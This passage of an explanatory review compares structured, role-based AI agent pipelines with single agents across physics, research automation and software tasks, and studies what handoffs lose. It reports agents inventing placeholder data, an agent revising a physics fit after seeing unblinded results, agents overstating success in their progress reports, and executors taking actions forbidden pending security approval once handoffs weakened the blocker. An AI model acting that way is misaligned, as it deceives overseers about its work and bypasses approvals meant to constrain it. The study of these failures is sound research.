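Yuan and Wang's two tests used sets of questions instead of client matters. They don't show how much work the citation checks would save a lawyer, or when the lawyer should review the draft.

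### A physics analysis in five fixed steps

Particle physics has some of the most closely documented scientific pipelines. Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, automated a search for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons, using public data from the Large Hadron Collider. An ordinary workflow program called Snakemake runs five steps in order:

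1. List the contents of the data files.
2. Convert the data into a simpler format.
3. Select and normalize the relevant events.
4. Separate likely Higgs events from the background.
5. Sort the events into categories that make the signal stand out most.

In each step, a supervisor agent turns the researcher's instructions into directions for a coder agent. The coder writes a program, and the system runs it. If the program fails, the system returns the error message and the code to the supervisor, which revises its directions. Neither agent can change the order of the steps.

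In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles, with up to five corrections per trial. The researchers combined the first three steps into one stage and ran each resulting stage 219 times, counting an output as correct only if it matched a reference solution. The agents succeeded in 58% of trials for data preparation, 88% for separating signal from background, and 74% for sorting into categories.

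In 41 of the 93 failed data preparations, every event had a weight of zero. In another 15, the coder had invented placeholder data. Neither mistake necessarily crashes a program, so both can go unnoticed. The researchers could detect them because they had the correct answer to compare against.

Gendreau-Distler and colleagues tested each stage separately, so a mistake in one stage did not affect the next. They did not measure how often the whole analysis succeeds, but if the same success rates held in a complete run and the failures were unrelated, it would succeed about 38% of the time (0.58 × 0.88 × 0.74).

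### A physics analysis with review gates

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues criticize systems that limit agents to writing code within predefined steps. Their own framework also has a fixed sequence of phases, but an executor agent chooses the method. Each phase must produce a written artifact and pass a review before the next one starts.

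| Phase | Main artifact | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Plan for selecting events and estimating errors | Four agents |
| Exploration | Survey of the data and the literature | The executor and a plot checker |
| Processing | Selected events and background estimates | One reviewer and a plot checker |
| Expected results | Statistical model and first full report | A panel and an arbiter |
| Partial unblinding | Results from 10% of the hidden data | The same panel, then a human |
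| Full unblinding | Results from all the data | One reviewer and a plot checker |
| Documentation | Final report and figures | A panel and an arbiter |

Physicists often hide the data in which a signal might appear until they have settled on a method, so that the result can't influence their choices. Revealing that data is called "unblinding". Here the pipeline stops after the agents have seen 10% of the data. A human then reads a summary and a checklist, and approves the next phase, requests changes or halts the analysis.

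A new agent process starts for each task and receives only the artifacts and instructions it needs. One reviewer receives the research question and the artifact but none of the framework's rules, so that it judges the work as an outside referee would. The arbiter combines the reviews, then either passes the phase, returns it to the executor, or escalates problems that need human judgment or a change to an earlier phase. It can't play down certain warnings from the plot checker, such as one about a negative number of events.

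Moreno and colleagues used the framework for six analyses and compared nine of the resulting values with published ones. Eight were within two standard deviations of the published value, and the ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations below it. Some of the agreement reflects wide margins of error. For example, the agents measured the strength of a Higgs signal as 1.20 ± 1.13, while the published value is 1.01 ± 0.41. The study is a demonstration, with no repeated runs under the same conditions and no comparison with a simpler system.

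The Higgs analysis also shows a limit of the unblinding gate. The first fit to the unblinded data gave a signal strength of 0.34. The agent then replaced an arbitrary assumption about the background with a measurement it had already made but not used in the fit, and the result moved to 1.20, close to the theoretical prediction of 1. The change may well have been correct, but the agent made it after seeing the result, which blinding is meant to prevent.

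A physicist can also stay involved throughout. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), the physicist sets the goals, reviews the output of every round and makes all the physics decisions. This takes more of the physicist's time, but the physicist can catch a wrong choice before later steps depend on it.

### From a research question to a paper

Other pipelines try to cover a whole research project. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes Agent Laboratory, in which specialized agents review the literature, run experiments and write a report, in that order. A person can join through an optional co-pilot mode. The AI Scientist also began as a linear pipeline, but its successor uses tree search to branch into alternative experiments and run some in parallel.

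These systems involve people at different points. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the human deals only with a management agent. The research agent decides when to ask a critic for comments, and a reviewer assesses its work. *HLER* (2026), an economics pipeline, requires a researcher's decision at two points. It completed 12 of 14 runs without other help. In the other two, the statistics agent recorded an error and stopped so the researcher could adjust the sample and start again.

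In HLER's tests, when the agent that proposes research questions knew what the dataset contained, 87% of its questions were feasible, compared with 41% when it didn't. Many of the unworkable questions needed variables that the data didn't have. In a strictly sequential pipeline, a later agent might discover this only after the literature review and the plan were complete.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared research pipelines with general-purpose agents. In the main task, each system had to reproduce a project that decodes movement from brain recordings, in seven stages from literature review to paper. Each system had two runs, and two language models graded the work against the original paper, which the systems had not seen.

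Using GPT-5.5, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 45.0 out of 100, and two versions with added research skills scored 43.0 and 39.2. Two systems with their own research workflows, DeepScientist and AutoResearchClaw, scored 37.3 and 21.4. AutoResearchClaw broke down twice at the same stage, once because of a missing software import and once because it misidentified the dataset. The systems also differed in their instructions and software, so the workflow may not be the only reason for the gap. A newer model made a larger difference, with Codex scoring 70.6 on GPT-6 Astra.

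Jiang and colleagues then ran three general-purpose agents one stage at a time, giving them inputs from the original paper instead of their own earlier work. The agents' average scores rose by 12.2 to 21.3 points, so much of what looks like poor experimental work may begin with a weak plan. Because these agents had no research pipeline, the result also shows that early mistakes can carry forward without handoffs between specialized roles.

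The systems' own progress reports were unreliable. GPT-6 Astra reported success on eight of the ten claims it had to establish, but only four met criteria the researchers had set in advance. Jiang and colleagues tested only two projects, so other kinds of research might give different results. The evidence for Agent Laboratory is even weaker. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) left Agent Laboratory out of its comparison because the system couldn't complete the whole process under the same conditions.

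### Step order and outside checks

Almost every pipeline here has some fixed order, but the designers fixed different things.

| System | Fixed in advance | Open during the run | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | Interview, note, physician's review | The questions and when to stop | Later tests and the final diagnosis |
| L-MARS | Citation repair comes after the draft | How often to search | The cited source |
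| Five-step Higgs analysis | All five steps | The code within each step | A reference solution |
| Physics analysis with review gates | Phases, reviews and the human gate | The method, and returns to earlier phases | Published measurements |

The five-step Higgs analysis is the most rigid of the three. Legal research is less rigid because one source often leads to another, and nobody can say in advance how many searches a question will take. In medicine, the agents can adapt the interview to the patient, but the order of the other steps stays fixed because a physician has to approve any advice before the patient receives it.

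Several of these checks exist only in experiments because they require knowing the answer in advance. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues had a reference solution, and Vedadi and colleagues knew which condition each actor was portraying. A clinic or laboratory that uses agents on a new problem has no known answer to check against. The agents of Moreno and colleagues also made what may be the first measurement of how particle jets split in electron–positron collisions, and no published value exists to confirm it.

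As a partial substitute for expert judgment, physicists can add an artificial signal of known strength to the data and check whether the analysis recovers it. The framework of Moreno and colleagues requires this test before unblinding. Diagnosis has no close equivalent, so a physician's judgment is harder to replace.

*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) recommends keeping exploration separate from the chain of evidence behind the final result. Agents could then try steps in any order while looking for a method, and follow a fixed, repeatable sequence only for the analysis that a scientist must check and sign.

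## Is a structured pipeline more reliable than a loose one, or than a single agent?

Most developers of pipelines for software, medicine or physics haven't run the same agents with looser handoffs, so we can't tell from their results what the structure adds. Barrak made that comparison, using questions for which a program could mark every agent's answer right or wrong.

### Three agents, one question

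The experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, although one passage of the paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. The 673 multiple-choice questions came from three benchmarks: 127 on programming from PythonIO, 283 on logic from LogiQA, and 263 from AGIEval, a collection of standardized exams. All three agents attempted the whole question, each after seeing any earlier answers, and the critic's answer was final. The planner therefore did not write a specification like the one in the data-export example.

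Barrak tested eight teams, three using one model for every role and five using a mixture, and ran each as both a simple and a structured pipeline. In the simple pipeline, each agent received the question and the current answer and returned a single letter. In the structured pipeline, which the paper calls "accountable", the system checked each agent's output, passed it on in a consistent format and recorded every stage.

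An algorithm then compared each stage with the answer key. It counted a repair when an agent turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a harm when an agent turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the final answer was wrong, the algorithm assigned the blame as follows:

1. If the executor had been right, the critic is to blame.
2. Otherwise, if the planner had been right, the executor is to blame.
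3. Otherwise, the planner is to blame.

Suppose the correct answer is C, and the planner says B, the executor C and the critic B. The executor's step counts as a repair and the critic's as a harm, and the failure is attributed to the critic, although the planner made the same mistake. If all three are wrong, the failure is attributed to the planner, even if the critic reached a different wrong answer independently. The rule therefore favors Barrak's conclusion that most failures start with the planner. It also requires an answer key.

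Structured handoffs raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 comparisons, made no difference in two and lowered it in five. The largest gain was on PythonIO, where the team with Claude in all three roles went from 61.42% to 97.64%. An all-GPT-4o team rose from 57.41% to 77.19% on AGIEval. The largest loss was 2.28 points on AGIEval, for a team with Claude as planner and critic and GPT-4o as executor. Barrak suggests that strict handoffs sometimes leave later agents too little flexibility. On LogiQA the effects were small, and the all-GPT-4o and all-Claude teams each lost a tenth of a point or less.

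### Gains before the first handoff

The paper also reports how often each model was wrong as planner, so readers can check how much the later agents contributed. In this table, the two pipeline columns cover teams with the same model in every role. The planner column covers all the structured teams in which that model planned.

| Benchmark | Model | Alone | As planner | Simple pipeline | Structured pipeline |
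|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PythonIO | Claude | 53.5% | 96.1% | 61.4% | 97.6% |
| PythonIO | GPT-4o | 69.3% | 89.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| PythonIO | Gemini | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| AGIEval | Claude | 58.2% | 86.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| AGIEval | GPT-4o | 43.7% | 59.5% | 57.4% | 77.2% |
| AGIEval | Gemini | 92.4% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| LogiQA | Claude | 79.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
| LogiQA | GPT-4o | 67.5% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
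| LogiQA | Gemini | 84.5% | 84.8% | 81.3% | 85.2% |

As planner, Claude was right on about 96% of the PythonIO questions before any other agent received anything. The executor and critic can account for less than two points of the all-Claude team's 36-point gain. Even if all 15 of Claude's planning errors had come from the all-Claude team, its planner would still have been right on 88% of the questions.

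The same model scored 54% alone and 96% as planner, and something other than handing off work must explain the difference. The most likely cause is the prompt or the answer format. GPT-4o typically answered in under a second when working alone, which leaves little time to write out reasoning, so a format that asks for reasoning before the answer letter could make a large difference. Barrak reports no run in which a single agent used the structured format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the handoffs.

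GPT-4o on AGIEval is the clear exception. It was right 59.5% of the time as planner, and the all-GPT-4o team finished at 77.2%, so the executor and critic corrected many of the planner's mistakes. But they also gave the same model two more attempts at the question, which may explain some of the gain. A fairer test of the handoffs would compare the team with a majority vote over three independent answers.

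Structured handoffs had a different benefit in the mixed teams. In the simple pipelines on PythonIO, the last model almost entirely determined the score. Teams that ended with Gemini scored 99%, those that ended with GPT-4o scored 72% to 73%, and those that ended with Claude scored 61% to 64%. A team that started with Gemini, which is almost never wrong on these questions, could still score only 72% because GPT-4o gave the final answer. With structured handoffs, the same teams scored 98% to 99%. A better prompt can't explain all of that improvement, because GPT-4o was right only 89% of the time as planner. As critic, GPT-4o must usually have kept Gemini's correct answers.

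| Model | Executor: repair | Executor: harm | Critic: repair | Critic: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |
| Gemini | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |

Barrak uses these rates to recommend Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. But the executors didn't all receive the same plans. Claude followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, in one of its three teams. Gemini followed only Claude or itself and had fewer mistakes to repair, so its low repair rate doesn't show that it is bad at correcting errors.

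### The best pipelines and Gemini alone

Gemini alone scored 92.40% on AGIEval, 99.21% on PythonIO and 84.45% on LogiQA. The recommended team matched it on the first two but scored 83.75% on LogiQA. The all-Gemini team beat Gemini alone by only three questions out of 263 on AGIEval and two out of 283 on LogiQA.

The paper gives two LogiQA scores for the team with Gemini as planner and executor and GPT-4o as critic. The results table lists 82.28%, which is below Gemini alone, but the text gives 85.51% and describes it as the best result on that benchmark. Each score is consistent with the gain over the simple version reported in the same place, 3.76 points in the table and 6.99 in the text. Neither score changes the overall comparison much.

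The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models. Barrak reports a median delay of about 2 seconds in the lightest settings and 20 to 25 seconds in the heaviest. Gemini alone took 11 to 15 seconds, so a developer who already uses it would wait up to about twice as long for almost no extra accuracy.

Barrak argues that pipelines are meant for longer work whose intermediate steps people need to inspect, and doesn't set out to beat the best single model. Multiple-choice questions can't test that argument, but on those questions better handoffs helped weak teams much more than strong ones.

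### Stricter roles and looser sequences

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier on longer tasks, most of them adapted from real software bugs. The operating system enforced the roles: the planner could read the full requirements but couldn't touch the code, the executor could edit the code but received only a brief, and the verifier read the requirements and the executor's evidence before giving a verdict. In a looser version, the prompts described the roles but nothing enforced them, and all the agents shared their tools and message history.

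Across 400 valid runs on 25 tasks, pass rates didn't differ significantly between the versions. Enforcing the role boundaries cut the verifier's attempts to edit the code from 256 to 72, but raised the number of times the executor did its own planning from 261 to 416. Strict boundaries kept the verifier out of the executor's work, which makes its verdict more independent.

*PDDLCoder* (2026) compared a fixed step order with a free one for a single agent that translates problems into PDDL, a formal language that planning software can read. In the fixed version, the agent describes the domain, with up to five rounds of syntax corrections, then describes the problem in the same way, and then starts again with feedback on the resulting plan. In the free version, the agent has the same tools but isn't tied to that sequence. The free version did better in every domain tested. Because both versions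 use one agent, the result is evidence against a rigid step order but not against handoffs.

*AblateCell* (2026) gives evidence for separate roles. The system reruns published software for modeling cells, then removes parts of it to find out which ones matter. When the developers merged its planner and executor into one agent, the success rate fell from 88.9% to 65.4% and the cost rose from about $6.30 to $9.80, because the combined agent managed its context poorly. These figures are averages over only three pieces of software, and the developers had built the rest of the system around the split. Even so, the drop in success rate is much larger than any difference TeamBench found between enforced and prompted roles.

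### One agent with the same budget

A team of agents usually uses more computation than the single agent it is compared with. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore gave both the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning.

They begin with an argument from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the message that one agent in a pipeline passes to the next. If the sender produces *M* from *C* alone, then

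*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than the context did. A single agent with the full context could write the same message to itself and reason from that, so its best possible error rate is no higher than the pipeline's.

The argument holds only if the single agent makes good use of its whole context and no new information enters between the agents. Real models often fail to meet the first condition when the context is long or noisy. A reviewer that runs the code breaks the second, because it learns something that wasn't in the executor's message, so the inequality doesn't apply to that kind of review.

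The experiment used questions that require several facts in a row, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. In the main pipeline, a planner divides the question into ordered steps, workers solve them one after another and pass their results forward, and a final agent combines the results. In the debate version, two agents answer, criticize each other, and leave the decision to a third. These are the average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions:

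| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Sequential pipeline | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. At budgets of 1,000 tokens and above, the pipeline scored three to four points lower than the single agent, while debate almost matched the single agent.

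Tran and Kiela also looked at the questions on which the two approaches disagreed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the pipeline was right on 72. The pipeline considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but it also drifted from the question. In 23 cases it wrote the correct answer in an intermediate step but left it out of the final response.

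The pipeline did outperform the single agent when the context was badly damaged. With 30% of the words replaced by random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the pipeline was clearly better. Masking words had a similar effect, but the single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added. The study covers only text questions without tools, so it can't show what happens when agents write and run code.

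*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies to find out how often the choice of baseline explains a team's success. Many papers compare a team with one answer from one model. A stronger baseline takes several independent answers from the same model and combines them by voting. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team beat a single answer, it tied or lost to the vote. Across 474 comparisons with voting or with a matched budget, the team tied or lost 74% of the time and scored 4.2 points lower on average.

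These figures don't describe the whole field. Six of the nine studies were designed as skeptical audits of multi-agent systems, and many of the comparisons concern debates rather than pipelines. Tran and Kiela's experiment is one of the nine, so the review doesn't independently confirm it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Five debating agents answered 56.7% of a set of general questions correctly, using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent answers got 58.1% using about 14,000. In another test, five agents each saw only part of the evidence before debating. They chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing among the four options, while a single agent that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. A larger model might share evidence better, but the gap shows how much accuracy a team can lose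 when no agent sees all the evidence.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares one agent with four kinds of team on tasks that require tools and many steps. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without checking them. A centralized team has an orchestrator that assigns subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

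The study covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so each member of a team had less to spend than an agent working alone. None of the four is a role handoff pipeline with a fixed order. The centralized team comes closest, because it divides the work and passes it through a checking agent. Its average scores were:

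| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

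The financial tasks divide easily. One agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. All four kinds of team beat the single agent on these tasks.

In PlanCraft, where each action depends on the state left by the one before, all four kinds of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralized team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The recipe takes one lookup and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting job was necessary.

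Kim, Gu and colleagues gave the two benchmarks nearly the same complexity score, 0.41 for the financial tasks and 0.42 for PlanCraft, so difficulty can't explain the contrast. The benchmarks differed in whether the parts of a task could proceed separately. This counts against pipelines that split a strict sequence of steps among several agents, although a planner that writes a useful specification does more than look up a recipe.

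The study also proposes a threshold: once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, extra agents tend to stop helping. The researchers call this their most robust finding, but the evidence supports it only as a rule of thumb. The estimate that extra agents help less on tasks where a single agent does well doesn't survive their correction for having only six benchmarks. The result that best survives it is that all systems do better on those tasks. WorkBench is also an exception to the threshold, since the decentralized team improved on a single-agent score of 62.9% by 3.5 points.

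*TeamBench* found a similar pattern with explicit roles. On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the full team beat a single agent by only 0.5 points on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The team was 15.7 points ahead on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest and 8.8 points ahead on the next fifth, but 6.8 to 10.1 points behind on the rest. Some of this pattern may be luck, because the lowest-scoring tasks include some where the single agent had a bad run, and any second attempt would tend to score higher.

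Comparisons between models show the same pattern, with exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from working in a team, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 2.2. The roles in the Gemini team didn't contribute equally. Removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points, and adding the planner raised it by 2.4.

The benefit of dividing work among agents can depend on the model, even on the same task. *WybeCoder* (2026) writes programs along with proofs that they are correct. Splitting the work into subgoals for several agents helped with Gemini 3, but with GPT-5 and two versions of Claude 4.5 it did worse than a single agent. The single agents were especially efficient when the computing budget was small.

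### What "error amplification" measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues report two measures of how errors grow in a team, and the numbers are very different. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

*A*<sub>task</sub> = (1 − *P*<sub>team</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>single</sub>),

where *P* is the share of tasks completed. The researchers put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the same paper give slightly lower values, with 1.18 for independent teams and about 1.0 for the other three.

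Trace-level amplification estimates, from the agents' recorded activity, how much extra work results from coordination failures. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized ones, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralized ones. By the task-level measure, independent teams fail about a fifth more often, not 17 times as often. The trace-level figures fit the idea that a checking agent limits wasted work, but when the researchers accounted for the teams' other features, trace-level amplification had no clear effect of its own on success.

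A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, while a centralized team needed 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Per thousand tokens, the centralized team completed less than a third as many tasks as the single agent.

Some teams can recover part of that cost by mixing models. On *TeamBench*, a team with a Google planner and Anthropic models in the other two roles passed 26.7% of the tasks for $20.52, while an all-Anthropic team passed 22.7% for $39.58. An all-OpenAI team passed 18.7% for $2.09. The teams' ranking changed a lot between repeated runs, so the mixed team's four-point lead is less certain than the difference in cost.

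### The model or the harness

Handoffs are only one part of a harness, the software around a model. Several studies have compared the effect of the whole harness with that of the model. Most of the harnesses they tested run a single coding agent, so the studies can't isolate the effect of roles, but they do suggest how much difference a developer can expect from changing the harness.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 attempts by 19 coding agents at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Using a different model inside one harness, SWE-agent, changed the success rate by up to 51.5 points. Using a different harness with the same model made less difference, and the gap between harnesses shrank over three generations of Claude, from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9. Two agents with the same recent Claude model but different harnesses had the same outcome on 85%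 to 93% of the tasks.

The figures don't show a clean narrowing of the gap, because the last one compares a different pair of harnesses from the first two. The paper's results also include a third harness for Claude 4 Sonnet, made by the company EPAM, which scored 76.8%. SWE-agent scored 66.6% with that model, so the full gap in that generation is about 10 points, not 3.8. The scores also come from public leaderboard entries with one run per task, which the developers hadn't designed for comparison.

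*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) examines a related problem in the same leaderboard, where 93 of 111 models appear in only one harness, making it hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's. In a separate analysis of 35 runs in which models and harnesses overlap, the model accounted for 81% of the differences in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The split was similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 88%, 8% and 4%.

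How well a harness works sometimes depends on the model. EPAM's harness gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with it, compared with 38% to 39% with two others. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found that no harness led consistently. With a Qwen model, the OpenCode harness trailed two others by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the length limit. When a study tests only one model, a fault like that can look like a weakness of the whole design.

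A planned experiment avoids some of these problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in each of three harnesses on the same 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness had more influence on token use than on success. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

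Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found an even wider range. With the same model, changing the harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. The pass rate changed by 0 to 8 points, and most of those differences were within the margin of error. They recommend first setting a limit on tokens and delay, then choosing the model and harness that together pass the most tasks within it.

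## What gets lost when work passes from one agent to the next?

Tran and Kiela's inequality limits how much a message can convey but doesn't predict how far real messages fall below that limit, or what they leave out. Three experiments from 2026 studied this by tampering with handoffs. In one, agents rewrote a requirement until it no longer stopped the next agent. In another, researchers deleted the answers, the reasoning or the checks from agents' messages. In the third, researchers damaged or dropped messages in transit.

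### Requirements that stop binding

An agent has to send a vendor a redacted summary before a deadline, but the security review that must approve outside sharing hasn't happened. A reviewer agent notices this. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality that can wait, and the executor acknowledges the gap and requests the send action anyway. The example comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), who study this kind of loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. They use four fields to describe a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action:

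| Field | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the action is forbidden for now | Do not send |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Approval from the security review |
| Owner | Who can resolve it | The security reviewers |
| Fallback | What the agent may do instead | Request approval |

The main experiment has 1,296 episodes, each with three steps. First, a reviewer with the full record identifies the blocker, and it was correct every time. A second model call then writes the handoff. Finally, the executor sees the handoff and the goal, but not the company's policy, and picks an action from a list.

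Sun and colleagues varied how the second step treated the blocker. When the handoff passed it on unchanged, the executor never took a forbidden action. When the handoff left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, 76.7% of the blockers lost their force and 60.8% of the episodes ended in a forbidden action. A blocker counted as having lost its force if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or left out what the next agent needed to act on it.

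A smaller experiment compared several degrees of summarizing, with 48 episodes for each:

| Handoff | Simulated handoffs in a row | Blocker lost its force | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on unchanged | – | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 1 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 2 | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed handoff | 3 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Aggressive multihop compression | 4 | 100% | 79.2% |

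With light summaries, a quarter of the blockers no longer came across as binding, yet every executor still behaved correctly. A developer who checked only the final actions would have missed the problem.

The effect of each extra handoff can't be isolated from the table, because the last two versions also add pressure to agree and deliver. In the main experiment, which used different instructions, multihop compression weakened 97.2% of the blockers but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of the episodes. A version that kept the fields in a fixed structure weakened 27.8% of the blockers and led to no forbidden actions.

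Sun and colleagues chose these distortions themselves and told the executor that a caveat was no reason to stop, so the percentages don't measure how often a deployed team would lose a requirement. They also depend heavily on the model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of the blockers and never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its reasoning mode on, weakened 64.8% and took a forbidden action 58.3% of the time.

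The researchers then tested repairs on 64 of the handoffs, running each through two versions of the executor. Without repairs, 85.2% of the runs ended in a forbidden action, and the executor recognized the blocker in 6.2%. With all four fields restored, it recognized the blocker in 99.2% of the runs and took no forbidden actions.

The stop status mattered most. When the researchers restored every field except the stop status, forbidden actions came back in 7.0% of the runs. Leaving out any other single field caused none. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status eliminated forbidden actions, while adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%. A handoff evidently has to forbid the action until the approval arrives, not just mention that the approval is missing.

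The full repair added four sentences and also replaced the action that the handoff recommended, so some of the improvement may come from executors simply following the new recommendation.

A prompt that told the executor to check for authorization worked almost as well, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6%. However, it didn't change the handoffs, where 95.3% of the blockers were still weakened. If another agent later reads the same file without that prompt, it starts from the weakened blockers.

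### Deleting answers, reasoning and checks

Chun and Ahmed sorted the sentences in agents' messages into five kinds: answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's message, and statements that an answer is unchanged. They then reran five team designs on 4,133 test items, each time masking one kind of sentence before the next agent could read it. As a control, they masked random passages of similar length, which changed accuracy by little more than a point.

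The sequence of planner, solver and reviewer is the design closest to a role handoff pipeline. These are its accuracies with each of two Qwen models, one tuned for code and one for following instructions:

| Task | Model | Full messages | No answers | No reasoning | No verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Code | 59.2% | 70.1% | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Math | Instruction | 59.9% | 70.5% | 41.2% | 53.1% |
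| General questions | Code | 79.8% | 81.2% | 74.6% | – |
| General questions | Instruction | 83.0% | 85.9% | 79.0% | – |
| Reasoning about code | Code | 39.6% | 40.6% | 38.3% | 36.1% |
| Reasoning about code | Instruction | 36.3% | 38.4% | 32.9% | 30.7% |

Two cells are blank because the published figures can't be right. Masking verification reportedly raised accuracy on general questions by 24.47 points with one model and 18.87 with the other, which would put both models' accuracy above 100%. A second table in the paper lists exactly 100% for both.

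The clearest results are for math, where masking the reasoning lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 points in the team with assigned roles but raised it by 15 to 18 points in a team of three identical agents. The roles probably explain the difference. The planner is only allowed to plan, so its message is almost all reasoning, and masking that leaves the solver with almost nothing to follow. Identical agents can each solve the problem from scratch and may do better without seeing a predecessor's flawed attempt.

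Masking the answers raised the role-based team's math score by about 11 points. Chun and Ahmed suggest that repeated answers are redundant. Another possible explanation is that a reviewer tends to accept an answer it sees, but has to work out the result when it sees only the reasoning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Masking verification lowered math and code scores by three to seven points, but the paper doesn't mark any of these drops as statistically significant. So the evidence that agents need to see one another's checks is weaker than the evidence that they need the reasoning.

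Chun and Ahmed also tested a remedy. They told each agent to include "Reasoning" and "Verification" sections, and every agent after the first to add a "Reference" section responding to earlier messages. A program checked for these headings and returned the message up to three times if any were missing.

According to the abstract, this recovered up to 86.2% of failed cases, but the highest figure in the results is 86.0%. The role-based team reached 86.0% in math with both models, recovering 111 of 129 problems with one and 154 of 179 with the other. The team had solved all of these problems with full messages and failed them only after the researchers masked something. Because the random seeds were fixed, removing the mask should have recovered nearly all of them.

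Problems that the team had failed both with and without masking are a better test. Of these, the role-based team recovered 62.2% of the math problems with the code model but only 21.3% with the instruction model. The figures were 23.0% and 12.0% for general questions, and 8.1% and 11.8% for coding problems. Some of these recoveries may have come just from trying again, which the study didn't test separately. The study also tested the remedy only on failures, so it can't show whether the extra sections would have spoiled any correct answers.

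### Messages that arrive incomplete

Agents that run on different machines or call remote tools can also lose messages to ordinary network faults. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agent teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, answering questions from a forum, software repair and office work. In the main experiment, they deliberately introduced a fault into each of 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

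Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the run neither rejected the message nor stopped at the fault. The rate depended on the fault:

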